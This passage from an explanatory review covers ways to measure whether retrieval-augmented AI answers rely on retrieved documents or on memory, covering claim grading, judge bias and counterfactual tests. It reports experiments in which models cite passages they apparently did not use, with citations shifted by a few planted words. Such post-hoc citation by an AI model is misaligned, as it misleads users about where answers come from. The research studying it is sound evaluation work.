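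| Documents in the prompt | Original questions | Questions with new names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 1.4% |
| The correct supporting documents | 83.8% | 43.2% |
| Four retrieval systems, lowest to highest | 83.8% to 86.5% | 29.7% to 47.3% |

The four systems scored within three points of each other on the original questions, but their scores spread over almost 18 points on the new ones. That gap is 13 of only 74 questions, so the exact order of the systems is somewhat uncertain.

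The middle row is harder to interpret. Liu, Zhang and colleagues maintain that the new questions are as difficult as the old ones because the chain of facts has the same shape. Yet GPT-5's accuracy with the correct documents in its prompt fell by half. GPT-5 may have been relying partly on memory even when it had the documents, so many of its original answers may have depended on them less than they seemed to. Or the swapped names may have made the texts confusing to read. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

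Invented names also prevent a system from answering from memory, so a test that uses them can't measure how often that happens with real names. A system that does well on questions about Mellow Vibes Harmony can use documents when it can't rely on memory, but it may still answer the tenant's question from memory. SeedRG is therefore useful for comparing search methods, but it gives a poor estimate of how many of a deployed system's right answers lack support.

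The plain baseline can also miss some of what a model knows, because the model may decline to answer without documents and then answer from memory once it has some. Joren and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. Without documents, the model declined every question, so a baseline would have shown no correct answers from memory. With text that the judge considered insufficient, it answered 41% correctly. Some of those correct answers may be due to the judge's mistakes or clues in the text, but the baseline is clearly not an upper limit on what a model can answer without adequate support.

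### Evidence that models often decline

The best evidence against a gloomy reading of these results comes from Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*. They generated 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia sentences that cite a source, and used the cited web pages as the collection. Their prompt encouraged models to admit when they did not know. When the search step returned all the cited pages for a question, eight models declined only 2% to 10% of the time. When it did not, they declined 26% to 52% of the time. Four of the eight show the range:

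| When retrieval failed | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.4% | 18.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.3% | 15.4% | 39.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3% | 36.6% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.7% | 18.3% | 52.0% |

Do and colleagues conclude that frontier models already use retrieved text reliably, often detecting when it is irrelevant, and that developers should put their effort into the search step. The rise in refusals counts against any claim that models simply answer no matter what text they are given. But Chen and colleagues found that twelve small open models answered 40% to 99% of questions for which the text was insufficient, despite an explicit instruction to decline.

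Still, when retrieval failed, every model except Llama 3.3 70B answered more often than it declined. GPT-5 was right twice as often as it declined, which is excellent for accuracy but a problem for a tenant who needs to check the answers, because the retrieved documents don't support them. In a separate test, two models declined less as the number of retrieved documents grew, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

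Some of GPT-5's 55.4% was probably supported, though. The test counted retrieval as failed whenever any of the cited pages was missing from the five documents returned, even if another returned page stated the same fact. One result suggests that this happened often. Do and colleagues picked out the questions that a model had failed to answer without documents and for which retrieval had also failed. Leaving aside questions with a false premise, the models still answered 40% to 54% of these correctly when given the retrieved documents. Either the other pages contained the answer, in which case it was supported, or they gave the model enough of a hint to work it out or recall it, in which case it may not have been. Finding out which would require reading the retrieved pages or running a sufficiency judge over them.

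## Grading free-text answers claim by claim

A sufficiency judge gives one verdict on the whole retrieved text, but the text may support only part of an answer. The tenant's assistant made five claims, and the passage about deposit disputes supports three of them. Grading each claim separately shows which two lack support. Models usually do this grading because people are slow and expensive, but a model judge may pass an unsupported claim because it recognizes the claim as true.

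### Testing each claim twice

The evaluator asks the question without answer options. A language model or a simpler program then splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, so "within 30 days" becomes "the landlord must return the deposit within 30 days". A judge checks whether the retrieved text supports each claim, and separately checks whether the claim is true by comparing it with a reference answer or another trusted source. Answer matching only compares the whole answer with the reference answer.

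The assistant's paragraph scores 3 out of 5 for support and 4 out of 5 for truth, although it got full marks on the multiple-choice version. Sorting the claims by both support and truth gives four groups. The table compares the paragraph with another invented example, an answer that repeats an outdated fee from an old leaflet and adds two true details from memory.

| Claims | The assistant's answer | The other answer |
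|---|---|---|
| True and supported | 3 | 2 |
| True but unsupported | 1 | 2 |
| False but supported | 0 | 1 |
| False and unsupported | 1 | 0 |
| **Share supported** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Share true** | **80%** | **80%** |

Both answers get the same two scores, which average 70%, but one has twice as many right but unsupported claims as the other. By the bounds worked out earlier for accuracy, the two scores are compatible with any share of such claims from 20% to 40%, so an evaluator has to count these claims directly and report their share separately.

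Even that figure can mislead when averaged over many answers. Suppose two systems each write 100 answers of five true claims. One system always takes the requested fact from memory and four background details from the retrieved text. The other writes 80 answers with full support and 20 with none. In both cases 20% of the claims are true but unsupported, yet users of the first system never get a source for what they asked. A separate count of how often the claim that answers the question lacks support would show this difference.

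How the answer is split into claims also affects the score. If a program divides the deadline claim into "the landlord must return the deposit" and "the time limit is 30 days", the passage may well support the first of these, which would raise the support score from 3/5 to 4/6 even though the answer is the same.

### How the main scores work

Several of the tools in use today go back to four methods from 2023 and 2024. The simplest score is the share of claims that the retrieved text supports. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, had a model split each answer into a set of statements *S* and decide whether the retrieved text supported each one, with a brief explanation before each verdict. If *V* is the set of statements that passed, the score, which they call faithfulness, is

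$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

The deposit answer gets 3/5. Ragas needs no reference answer, so a developer can run it on live questions, but it can't distinguish the true deadline from the false double penalty and fails both.

Es and colleagues tested their Ragas score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages covering events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT answered each question once with the page's introduction and once without it, and people judged which answer was more faithful to the page. The answer they chose also had the higher Ragas score 95% of the time. But the events were too recent for ChatGPT's training data, so it could seldom have answered correctly from memory. The test probably contained few right but unsupported answers, the kind a judge is most likely to misgrade.

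Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, measured something closer to truth. They split a response *y* into a list of atomic facts *A<sub>y</sub>*, short statements with one piece of information each, and compared these with a trusted source *C*:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \,\in\, A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over its responses, excluding refusals. The method assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Equal weights suit the biographies Min and colleagues used better than they suit advice, because the deadline matters more to the tenant than the name of a form.

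Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia and scored ChatGPT at 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web, at 71.5%. Perplexity's citations did not help identify reliable sentences, since it attached them to 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, scored the citations themselves in a benchmark called ALCE. For a statement *s* that cites a set of passages *P*, an automatic checker *φ* returns 1 if a text establishes the statement and 0 if it does not. Citation recall is the share of statements that pass:

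$$\text{recall}(s) = 1 \iff P \neq \varnothing \;\text{ and }\; \varphi(P, s) = 1$$

Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation *p* counts as irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the others can support it without *p*:

$$p \text{ is irrelevant} \iff \varphi(p, s) = 0 \;\text{ and }\; \varphi(P \setminus \{p\}, s) = 1$$

A citation gets a point if it is not irrelevant and its statement has a recall of 1. *ALiiCE* (2024) argues that this rule can penalize a reasonable citation. If one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports half of it, the rule treats the second as redundant.

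An experiment by Gao and colleagues also shows that scoring against an answer key barely detects missing support. On ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT with five retrieved passages included 40.4% of the expected short answers, and its citation recall was 73.6%. They then had it answer without any passages and attached the best-matching passage to each sentence afterwards. It still included 38.3% of the expected answers, but citation recall fell to 26.7%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the matching step missed passages that supported the sentences.

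RAGChecker combines the tests for truth and support. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, compared every claim with the retrieved chunks and with a reference answer. They call the share of claims that match the reference but appear in no retrieved chunk "self-knowledge". Across eight systems and 4,162 questions, it ranged from 0.8% to 3.4%. The published figures for GPT-4 with keyword search are enough to fill in all four groups:

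| Share of claims | The retrieved text supports the claim | No retrieved chunk supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer contains it | 57.6% | 3.4% (self-knowledge) |
| The reference answer does not contain it | 30.3% (noise sensitivity) | 8.7% (hallucination) |

Ru and colleagues call every claim in the bottom row incorrect, but some may be true details that the reference answer omits. If the reference for the tenant's question were only "30 days", RAGChecker would count the three supported claims about complaints as incorrect. The self-knowledge figure is therefore a minimum, and up to 12.1% of GPT-4's claims (3.4% plus 8.7%) may have been true but unsupported. To narrow that range, an evaluator has to check whether the claims found in neither the reference answer nor the retrieved passages are true.

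A better search method lowered GPT-4's self-knowledge score from 3.4% to 1.4%. More of its true claims now had support in the retrieved text, whether or not the model had used that text to write them.

### Claim scores in current use

These methods are still in use. *ragR* (2026) rebuilds four Ragas-based scores for the programming language R. *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025) evaluates its systems with RAGChecker. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), a different project from the medical benchmark MIRAGE, extends claim and citation scoring to images, audio and video.

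In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) used Ragas to evaluate models released earlier in 2026. Each of their 47 scientific questions came with ten papers, some irrelevant. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 received the full text of all ten. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, received only the best-matching chunks. In one version, software also filtered those chunks and removed citations that did not support the claims they were attached to.

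| | Claims supported by any of the ten papers | Claims supported by the cited papers | Word overlap with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.9% | 41.7% | 0.188 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 52.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemma 4, ordinary retrieval | 74.1% | 74.1% | 0.132 |
| Gemma 4, with filtering | 78.4% | 75.8% | 0.126 |

The two larger models' answers came closest to the reference answers but had the least support. About 14% of GPT-5.5's claims had support somewhere in the ten papers but not in the ones it cited.

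Michaels and Johnson's figures don't establish their conclusion that these models answered mostly from what they had learned in training. More than half of the claims had support, and nobody checked how many of the rest were true. The prompt also asked for a synthesis of the papers, and a broad summarizing claim can fail a strict check even if the model drew it from them. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on a single model judge whose verdicts they had not calibrated. Right but unsupported answers would produce high agreement with a reference and low support, but counting them requires comparing the results of both tests for each claim.

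### Medical answers checked fact by fact

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation in health information: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. A list of references often shows only that the sources exist. The article cites SourceCheckup, a 2025 test of whether cited sources supported the medical statements in model responses. Sources with valid links did not always support the whole answer, even when the model used retrieval.

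In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) used claim grading to correct answers as well as score them. GPT-4o answered a question from seven passages of cancer guidelines, then split its answer into atomic facts, typically about seven. The system searched the guidelines again for each fact, and GPT-4o used the new passages to label it true or false. GPT-4o rewrote the facts it had labeled false, checked them again up to three times, and put the corrected facts back into the answer.

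People with medical training reviewed the results for 215 questions in four sets:

| Question set | Wrong facts that the check caught | Flags that were correct | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used for tuning (50) | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer (60) | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real hospital cases (40) | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
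| Neurology (65) | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The gain on the real cases is impressive, with 20 answers improved and 3 made worse. But outside the tuning set, the system missed about half of the wrong facts. The abstract reports that the method detected up to 80% of hallucinations, but that figure comes from another model, MedGemma, on the tuning set. GPT-4o detected 50%, 38% and 25% on the three cancer sets, and each percentage is based on at most about ten hallucinations. The process also used roughly ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as writing the first answer.

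The system searches again for every fact, so it doesn't test whether the text retrieved originally supports the answer. If it checked the assistant's 30-day claim, the new search might find the housing code, and the claim would pass. A high pass rate would therefore show only that the document collection supports the answers. The first search could still have returned the wrong passages every time.

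### High scores without better support

Some tools count contradicted claims when they should count supported ones. The passage about disputes mentions neither a deadline nor a penalty, so it contradicts none of the assistant's five claims. A tool that subtracts only contradicted claims would therefore score the answer 5 out of 5.

In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 250 biomedical questions, using five search methods and also no retrieved text. They scored the answers with DeepEval, a widely available tool. The faithfulness score was 0.978 without retrieved text and between 0.893 and 0.902 with it. Bal and Puhan explain that an answer can't contradict documents that are not there. Some of the answers written without retrieved text were probably also refusals, because the prompt told the model to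 report insufficient evidence when the documents lacked the answer. GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers.

An evaluator can detect this fault by running a grader on ordinary answers after removing the retrieved text. Almost nothing except refusals should pass.

Deleting claims can raise even a properly calculated support score. If the assistant drops the deadline and the double penalty, all three remaining claims have support and its score rises from 60% to 100%. The tenant no longer gets a false claim about penalties, but still gets no answer to the question and isn't told that the passage lacks one. FActScore has the same weakness, since it leaves out refusals and doesn't measure what a response omits. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts per response alongside the score.

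Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much deletion helps. They took 916 answers from RAGTruth, the collection that Niu and colleagues annotated, after a detector had flagged each of them. A second model, the verifier, estimated the probability that the source supported each of the 7,926 claims, and any claim below 50% went to repair. One version of the system deleted these claims. Another tried to rewrite them, and fell back on copying from the source or deleting if the rewrite failed a check. Three model judges from different families then looked for hallucinations:

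| Answers judged to contain a hallucination | Original | Claims deleted | Claims rewritten where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 97.7% |

Deletion did best with every judge, but it kept only 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. It also removed some supported text. One claim was that a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported only the prison term, but deletion removed both details. The researchers did not measure whether the repaired answers were still useful.

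Measuring completeness as well as support reduces the incentive to delete claims. In *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026) split the question into parts and the answer into claims. They report the share of parts that the answer covers and the share of claims that the retrieved text supports. An answer without the deadline would still get full marks for support, but it would score zero for completeness if the tenant had asked only about the deadline.

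### False alarms and missed hallucinations

The verifier in Mulakkayala and colleagues' system deleted many claims that human annotators had accepted. It flagged 2,584 of the 6,921 claims that the researchers could match to RAGTruth's labels, but annotators had marked only 1,035 of the flagged claims as hallucinations. Going by these labels, its precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was 0.401, and its recall (the share of marked claims that it caught) was 0.858. The system also edited 83.5% of the answers in which annotators had found no hallucination.

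However, the labels are incomplete. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-annotated 2,675 RAGTruth answers and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as in the original labels. In an earlier effort by other researchers, two independent reviewers checked 408 answers and raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. Some of the verifier's apparent false alarms were therefore probably correct, and 0.401 may understate its precision. Measuring by how much would require rechecking the same 1,549 claims.

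Judges can also make mistakes when a claim's support is spread across several passages. Yu and colleagues give the example of a company's rules for a free trial. One sentence limits extensions to the free-trial plan, another limits them to new users who have verified their identity, and a third sets their length at seven days. Together, these sentences support the claim that verified new users can extend the trial by seven days, but a judge that reads one short extract at a time finds no support. Yu and colleagues' method first checks each claim against short overlapping extracts, then against the whole text.

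On the 408 answers, this method detected hallucinated answers with a precision of 0.845 and a recall of 0.718. Its F1 score was 0.776, compared with 0.424 for the best other detector tested. The method was much less accurate at marking the exact words at fault, with an F1 of 0.475 on the larger set.

A detector can also score well while barely using the retrieved text. Magata and Shimomura (*Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, ICML 2026) examined detectors that read a model's internal activity as it processes an answer. They compared a detector's performance when the model processed the question, documents and answer with its performance when the model processed only the answer. On questions about long financial documents, the answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the detector's advantage over the baseline. In another set, where a model had written the false answers, the answer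 alone accounted for nearly all of the advantage, evidently because the detector could recognize the false answers by their wording.

A detector that relies only on wording can't find right but unsupported answers. "The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days" has the same words whether the prompt contains the housing code or only the passage about disputes, so the detector gives both the same verdict. Magata and Shimomura did not study judges that split answers into claims, and the detectors made some use of the documents. But any grader can be checked the same way, by running it without the retrieved text. If the grader performs nearly as well, the test set isn't measuring support.

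### Judges that recognize a true claim

A model judge can draw on its training data as well as the retrieved text. When it checks whether the passage about disputes supports the 30-day deadline, it may pass the claim because the correct deadline was in its training data. It then labels a right but unsupported claim "true and supported", which leads to an undercount of the claims that most need counting.

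The results for FActScore's automatic judges point in this direction. Without a source, ChatGPT judged 82.1% of the claims in another model's biographies to be true, while human annotators found that Wikipedia supported only 42.5%. With Wikipedia passages in the prompt, ChatGPT's estimate fell to 47.6%, and most of its remaining mistakes were passing claims that the source did not support. This evidence is indirect and comes from an old model. Many of the claims ChatGPT passed were also false, so it was accepting plausible claims as well as facts it had learned in training. But the result fits Valjakka and colleagues' finding that most model judges agreed with people more about truth than about support.

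An overall accuracy figure can hide this leniency. Suppose a batch contains 100 unsupported claims, of which 80 are false and 20 are true. A judge that flags 72 of the false claims and 10 of the true ones has a recall of 82%, even though it misses half of the right but unsupported claims.

A simple way to test whether a judge is grading support is to change the claim and keep the passage. The dispute passage supports neither a 30-day deadline nor a 45-day one, so the judge should reject both. If it accepts the 30-day claim and rejects the 45-day one, it is grading whether the claims are true rather than whether the passage supports them.

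Requiring the judge to quote the supporting passage makes this mistake harder to make. Yu and colleagues' method must quote the sentences that support each claim it passes, and a program can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the retrieved text. No sentence in the dispute passage gives a deadline, so the judge would have no supporting sentence to quote. It might still quote a related sentence, such as one about what landlords usually do, and a person would have to notice that it doesn't support the claim. Choosing the right passage is also difficult. When Vladika and colleagues had GPT-4o find the guideline passage behind each fact, its first choice was correct 75% of the time, and the correct passage was among its first three 91.9% of the time.

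Using judges from several model families protects against the biases of any one family. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' experiment, which used a Qwen model as the verifier, the measured reduction from deletion was 39 percentage points with the Qwen judge, 26 with the Llama judge and only 4 with the Gemma judge. All three judges ranked the repair methods in the same order, so their verdicts are better evidence for ranking systems than for estimating how often a system hallucinates. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same public information, so several judges may all have learned the 30-day rule and make the same mistake.

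A sample graded by people can expose that shared mistake and correct the overall rate. People can judge support quite consistently. Choi and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement of 0.87 to 0.89 on whether a passage supported a claim, after allowing for chance. From such a sample, an evaluator can estimate the share *r* of unsupported claims that the model judge flags and the share *e* of supported claims that it flags by mistake. If the judge flags a share *f* of all claims, the actual unsupported share *p* follows from

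$$f = r\,p + e\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{f-e}{r-e}$$

The correction can be large. The verifier flagged 37.3% of the claims, but with *r* = 0.858 and *e* = 0.271, the corrected unsupported share is 17.4%, less than half of the raw figure. The formula works on new answers only if the judge has similar error rates on them. Estimating how many true claims lack support also requires a separate *r* for true claims, since the judge may be more lenient with them. The sample must therefore include claims that the judge passed, because a wrongly accepted 30-day deadline would be among them.

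## Changing the sources to see whether the answer changes

Even a judge that made no mistakes would pass an answer given from memory if the retrieved text stated the same thing. An assistant can give the 30-day deadline from memory or take it from the housing code, and the answer and citation can be the same either way. Comparing an answer with its sources therefore can't show whether the answer depends on them.

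An experiment can test whether an answer depends on the retrieved text. The evaluator keeps the question, the instructions and the model the same, changes the retrieved text, and runs the system again. If the answer changes and only the change in evidence can explain it, the first answer depended on that evidence. Researchers have removed passages, changed the facts in them, and copied words from an answer into an irrelevant passage to see whether the system then cites that passage.

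### Taking a passage away

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave a model the five passages that best matched a question and told it to answer only from those and to list the ones it used. They then picked one passage, preferably one that the model had listed and that the question set marks as supporting evidence. They asked the question again with that passage deleted, with it replaced by one that did not support the answer, and with a second copy of it added.

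| Right answers | Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA (200 questions) | Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA (100) | GPT-5.2, HotpotQA (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 58.5% | 54% | 69% |
| Key passage removed | 28.5% | 39% | 48% |
| Key passage replaced | 27.0% | 37% | 49% |
| Key passage duplicated | 58.5% | 51% | 67% |

The last row is a control. Adding a copy changes the prompt but not the evidence, and it made little difference to accuracy, so the drops in the middle rows come mostly from the lost evidence. In one example, Qwen was asked for the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. It correctly answered 9,984 when it had the passage on Brown County, Kansas, and "Unknown" when that passage was removed.

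GPT-5.2 still answered 48 of 100 questions correctly after the key passage was removed. Some of these answers probably came from memory and others from the four remaining passages, but the accuracy figures don't show which. An evaluator would have to check whether the remaining text supported each answer. Any correct answer it didn't support would be right but unsupported.

Removing one passage at a time can also miss an answer's dependence on the sources. For 51 questions, the search step returned at least two supporting passages. In seven of these cases, Qwen's answer stayed the same when either passage was removed but changed when both were. For example, if the housing code and a city leaflet both give the 30-day deadline, deleting only the code would make the assistant's answer look independent of the evidence.

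Deleting words from a source can change the answer merely by damaging the text. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) controls for this by making two edits of equal size. One masks every occurrence of the right answer, and the other masks random words. The difference between the results is the effect of having the answer in the text.

### Changing the fact

Removing a source can also fail to show that the model used it. A model that read the deadline in the housing code may give the same answer from memory once the code is removed. Changing the deadline in the code from 30 to 45 instead makes the passage conflict with the model's memory, so the answer shows which one the model followed.

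*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) automated this kind of substitution to produce 99,094 altered quiz questions. The software finds the name, date or number in a passage that answers the question and replaces every occurrence with another of the same type and similar length, drawn from a bank of 76,953. In a passage about Lourdes, for example, the Virgin Mary appears to Kiyomori instead of Saint Bernadette Soubirous. A model that answers "Kiyomori" has used the passage rather than its memory, which would have given "Bernadette".

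They did not test any models, and some of the substitutions would make poor tests. In one altered passage, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the Amritsar White Sox also appear. A model that answers "Chicago" may have read the passage closely and detected that it makes no sense. In another example, the answer key lists "Sri Lanka", but the altered passage, as printed, still names the Maldives, so a model that copied the passage would be counted as answering from memory. All 200 items in an audit passed, but the audit checked only whether the words had changed correctly, not whether the result was believable.

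Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested models this way in *FIDES*. They built three sets of 8,000 questions that models could already answer from memory, then changed the answer in each passage. The prompt told the model to use only the references. With ordinary retrieval, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave the altered answer in 58.5% to 78.1% of cases. Memory could explain at most the remaining 22% to 42%, because the score also counts refusals and differently worded answers as failures.

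FIDES itself is a method for making models follow the passage more often. At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the passage in the prompt and once without it. The method combines the two sets of scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = (1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{with passage}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{without passage}}$$

If *α* is 0, the model writes as usual. A larger *α* favors tokens that the passage makes more likely and penalizes those the model would have written without it. The method raises *α* where the passage and the model's memory seem to conflict. In one test, *α* averaged 0.84 on words in the answer and 0.25 on function words such as "the". With this method, the same four models gave the altered answer in 81.7% to 92.5% of cases.

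Yu, Xing and colleagues state that a model using their method can faithfully follow wrong evidence. A high score is not always good, then. If a typing error in a drug guideline turned 5 mg into 500 mg, a model that repeated the error would get full marks for following its source, and a model that kept to 5 mg would get none. The best response would report the guideline's figure and warn that it looks wrong, and the scoring needs a separate category for such responses. Believable substitutions avoid much of this problem. A legislature could well change a deposit deadline to 45 days, and an assistant that won't repeat the new figure from an altered code probably won't repeat it from a real amendment either.

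### Replacing every name in the document

Substitution creates a conflict between the model's memory and the source, and the model may behave differently when the two agree. If it relies on memory only when a figure in the source conflicts with what it learned in training, the test will produce answers from memory that are rare in ordinary use. The model might also copy an unfamiliar figure from the passage but make less use of the passage when it contains nothing new.

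In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the conflict by making whole documents fictitious. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each, and generated ten versions of every document with new names, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent, so that the dead and injured in an accident, for example, still added up to the number of casualties. Fifteen people checked and corrected the material, which took about 200 hours.

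All nine models were less accurate on the fictitious documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 points, for a small model on questions that require inference. Familiar subject matter evidently helps models answer from a document.

But the models rarely gave the real-world answer in place of the fictitious one. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the fact in the original article. This is good evidence that models don't habitually ignore the document and answer from memory. The evidence is weaker for familiar documents, because a model has much less to recall about invented names. A model that relies on the document for questions about a fictitious space program could still answer questions about Apollo from memory.

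Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the share they replaced rose toward half, then partly recovered as the document became entirely fictitious. The models had more trouble with a mix of real and false details than with a consistent fiction, which supports the worry that results from tests with conflicting information don't carry over to ordinary use.

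GPT-5's accuracy with the correct documents fell by half when SeedRG swapped unfamiliar names into the questions. Accuracy fell much less in the tests whose documents people had checked by hand. This makes it more likely that SeedRG's swaps had made the texts confusing than that GPT-5 had been relying on memory, although those tests used different models and questions.

### Changing the instructions instead

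In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) changed the prompt rather than the passages. They split 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 HotpotQA questions into about 35,000 sub-questions, which they call facets. Three older models answered each facet under three conditions: told to use only the retrieved passages, allowed to use memory as well, and given no passages.

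Elchafei and colleagues labeled evidence "overridden" if the search step had found relevant passages and the model failed under the strict instruction but succeeded under another condition. This happened for 28.4% of the medical sub-questions and 42.3% of the general ones. Missing evidence accounted for only 7.0% of the medical sub-questions and 5.8% of the general ones. The researchers conclude that models ignore good evidence far more often than the search step fails to find it.

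Their own worked example casts doubt on this. The question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl went on to win the Heisman Trophy, college football's main individual award. Under the strict order, the model replied that it had no answer. When free to use memory, it correctly named Billy Vessels. The search step appeared to have worked because the passages closely resembled the question, but an automatic check gave the first half of the answer a support score of 0.00 and the second half 0.103, where 1 is full support. The passages probably did not contain the answer. If so, the model was right to decline at first, and its later answer did not override the passages but was right but unsupported.

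The 28.4% and 42.3% thus combine cases where a model ignored the evidence with cases where it filled a gap from memory. A sufficiency judge could have separated the two kinds of case. The figures are also shares of sub-questions, so they don't show how many complete answers had either problem.

### Planting words to see whether the citation moves

The designs so far test answers, but Wallat and colleagues tested citations. They reasoned that if a citation shows where a statement came from, adding irrelevant material should not change the citation when the answer stays the same. They had Command R+, a model built for retrieval, answer questions with citations. They then copied a short statement from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another document and asked the question again. If the model cited that document, this would suggest that it had chosen the citation by matching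 words after writing its answer.

The result depended on where they planted the words:

| Document that received the words | How often the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| One that the model had judged relevant but never cited | 57% |
| One that it had cited for something else | 55% |
| A random one | 12% |

The often-repeated "up to 57%" is the figure in the first row. It covers only the reruns in which the old statement reappeared, which were 63% to 70% of reruns across the experiment. Wallat and colleagues' abstract shortens the result to "up to 57% of the citations", and Jain and Vedam repeat it in that form. The experiment measured how often one model cited documents altered to attract a citation, so the figure doesn't show how many ordinary citations point to documents the model hadn't used.

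In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and a stricter format. Each answer used five passages, and each sentence had to end with exactly one citation. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and left the cited passage in the prompt.

In one case, the researchers asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited that summary.

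### The control that the first experiment lacked

Khan and Bhuyan's main improvement was to ask how often the model would have cited the altered passage if they had planted nothing. They subtract that rate from the raw one:

$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{nothing planted})$$

In their main condition, Khan and Bhuyan chose a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited for the sentence. Removing the four added words restores the original prompt exactly, and the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, so the second term is zero. The citation moved for 14.0% of sentences on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 14.8% on HAGRID, which all draw on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on RAGTruth, which draws on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, but pooling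 the three sets gives 12.9%, which is closer to one in eight.

The control made the most difference when they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Counting a citation to that passage anywhere in the answer as a success gave raw rates of 79% to 90%, but they had selected the passage because the answer already cited it. On Natural Questions, the model cited it in 58 of 69 cases with the words planted and in 69 of 69 without them, so planting lowered the rate by 15.9 points. When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, planting had an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from a similar condition, but they looked for the old statement in the new answer, which should have prevented this mistake.

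Even when the citation moves, the model may have used the passage it cited first. It may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times and cited the wrong source the second time. The cartoon summary also contained the planted words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this second possibility but have not checked the cases by hand to see how often it applies. Their test does show that four shared words can be enough to make the model cite a passage.

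Research on how a model works internally supports the same conclusion. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B each question twice, once with a supporting document and once with an irrelevant one, and looked for the internal components that produce its citations. According to the summary in *Cited but Unused* (2026), the model uses shallow rules of thumb to choose citations, in a process parallel to the one that produces the answer. If so, a model can give a wrong citation for an answer it took from the documents, or a correct one for an answer from memory.

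### Search agents trained on right answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, which are models trained to search, read and answer over several steps. All three started from the same Qwen model, and their training rewarded right final answers. R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its search. The table shows the share of sentences whose citation moved to the planted passage.

| Question set | Original Qwen model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
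|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

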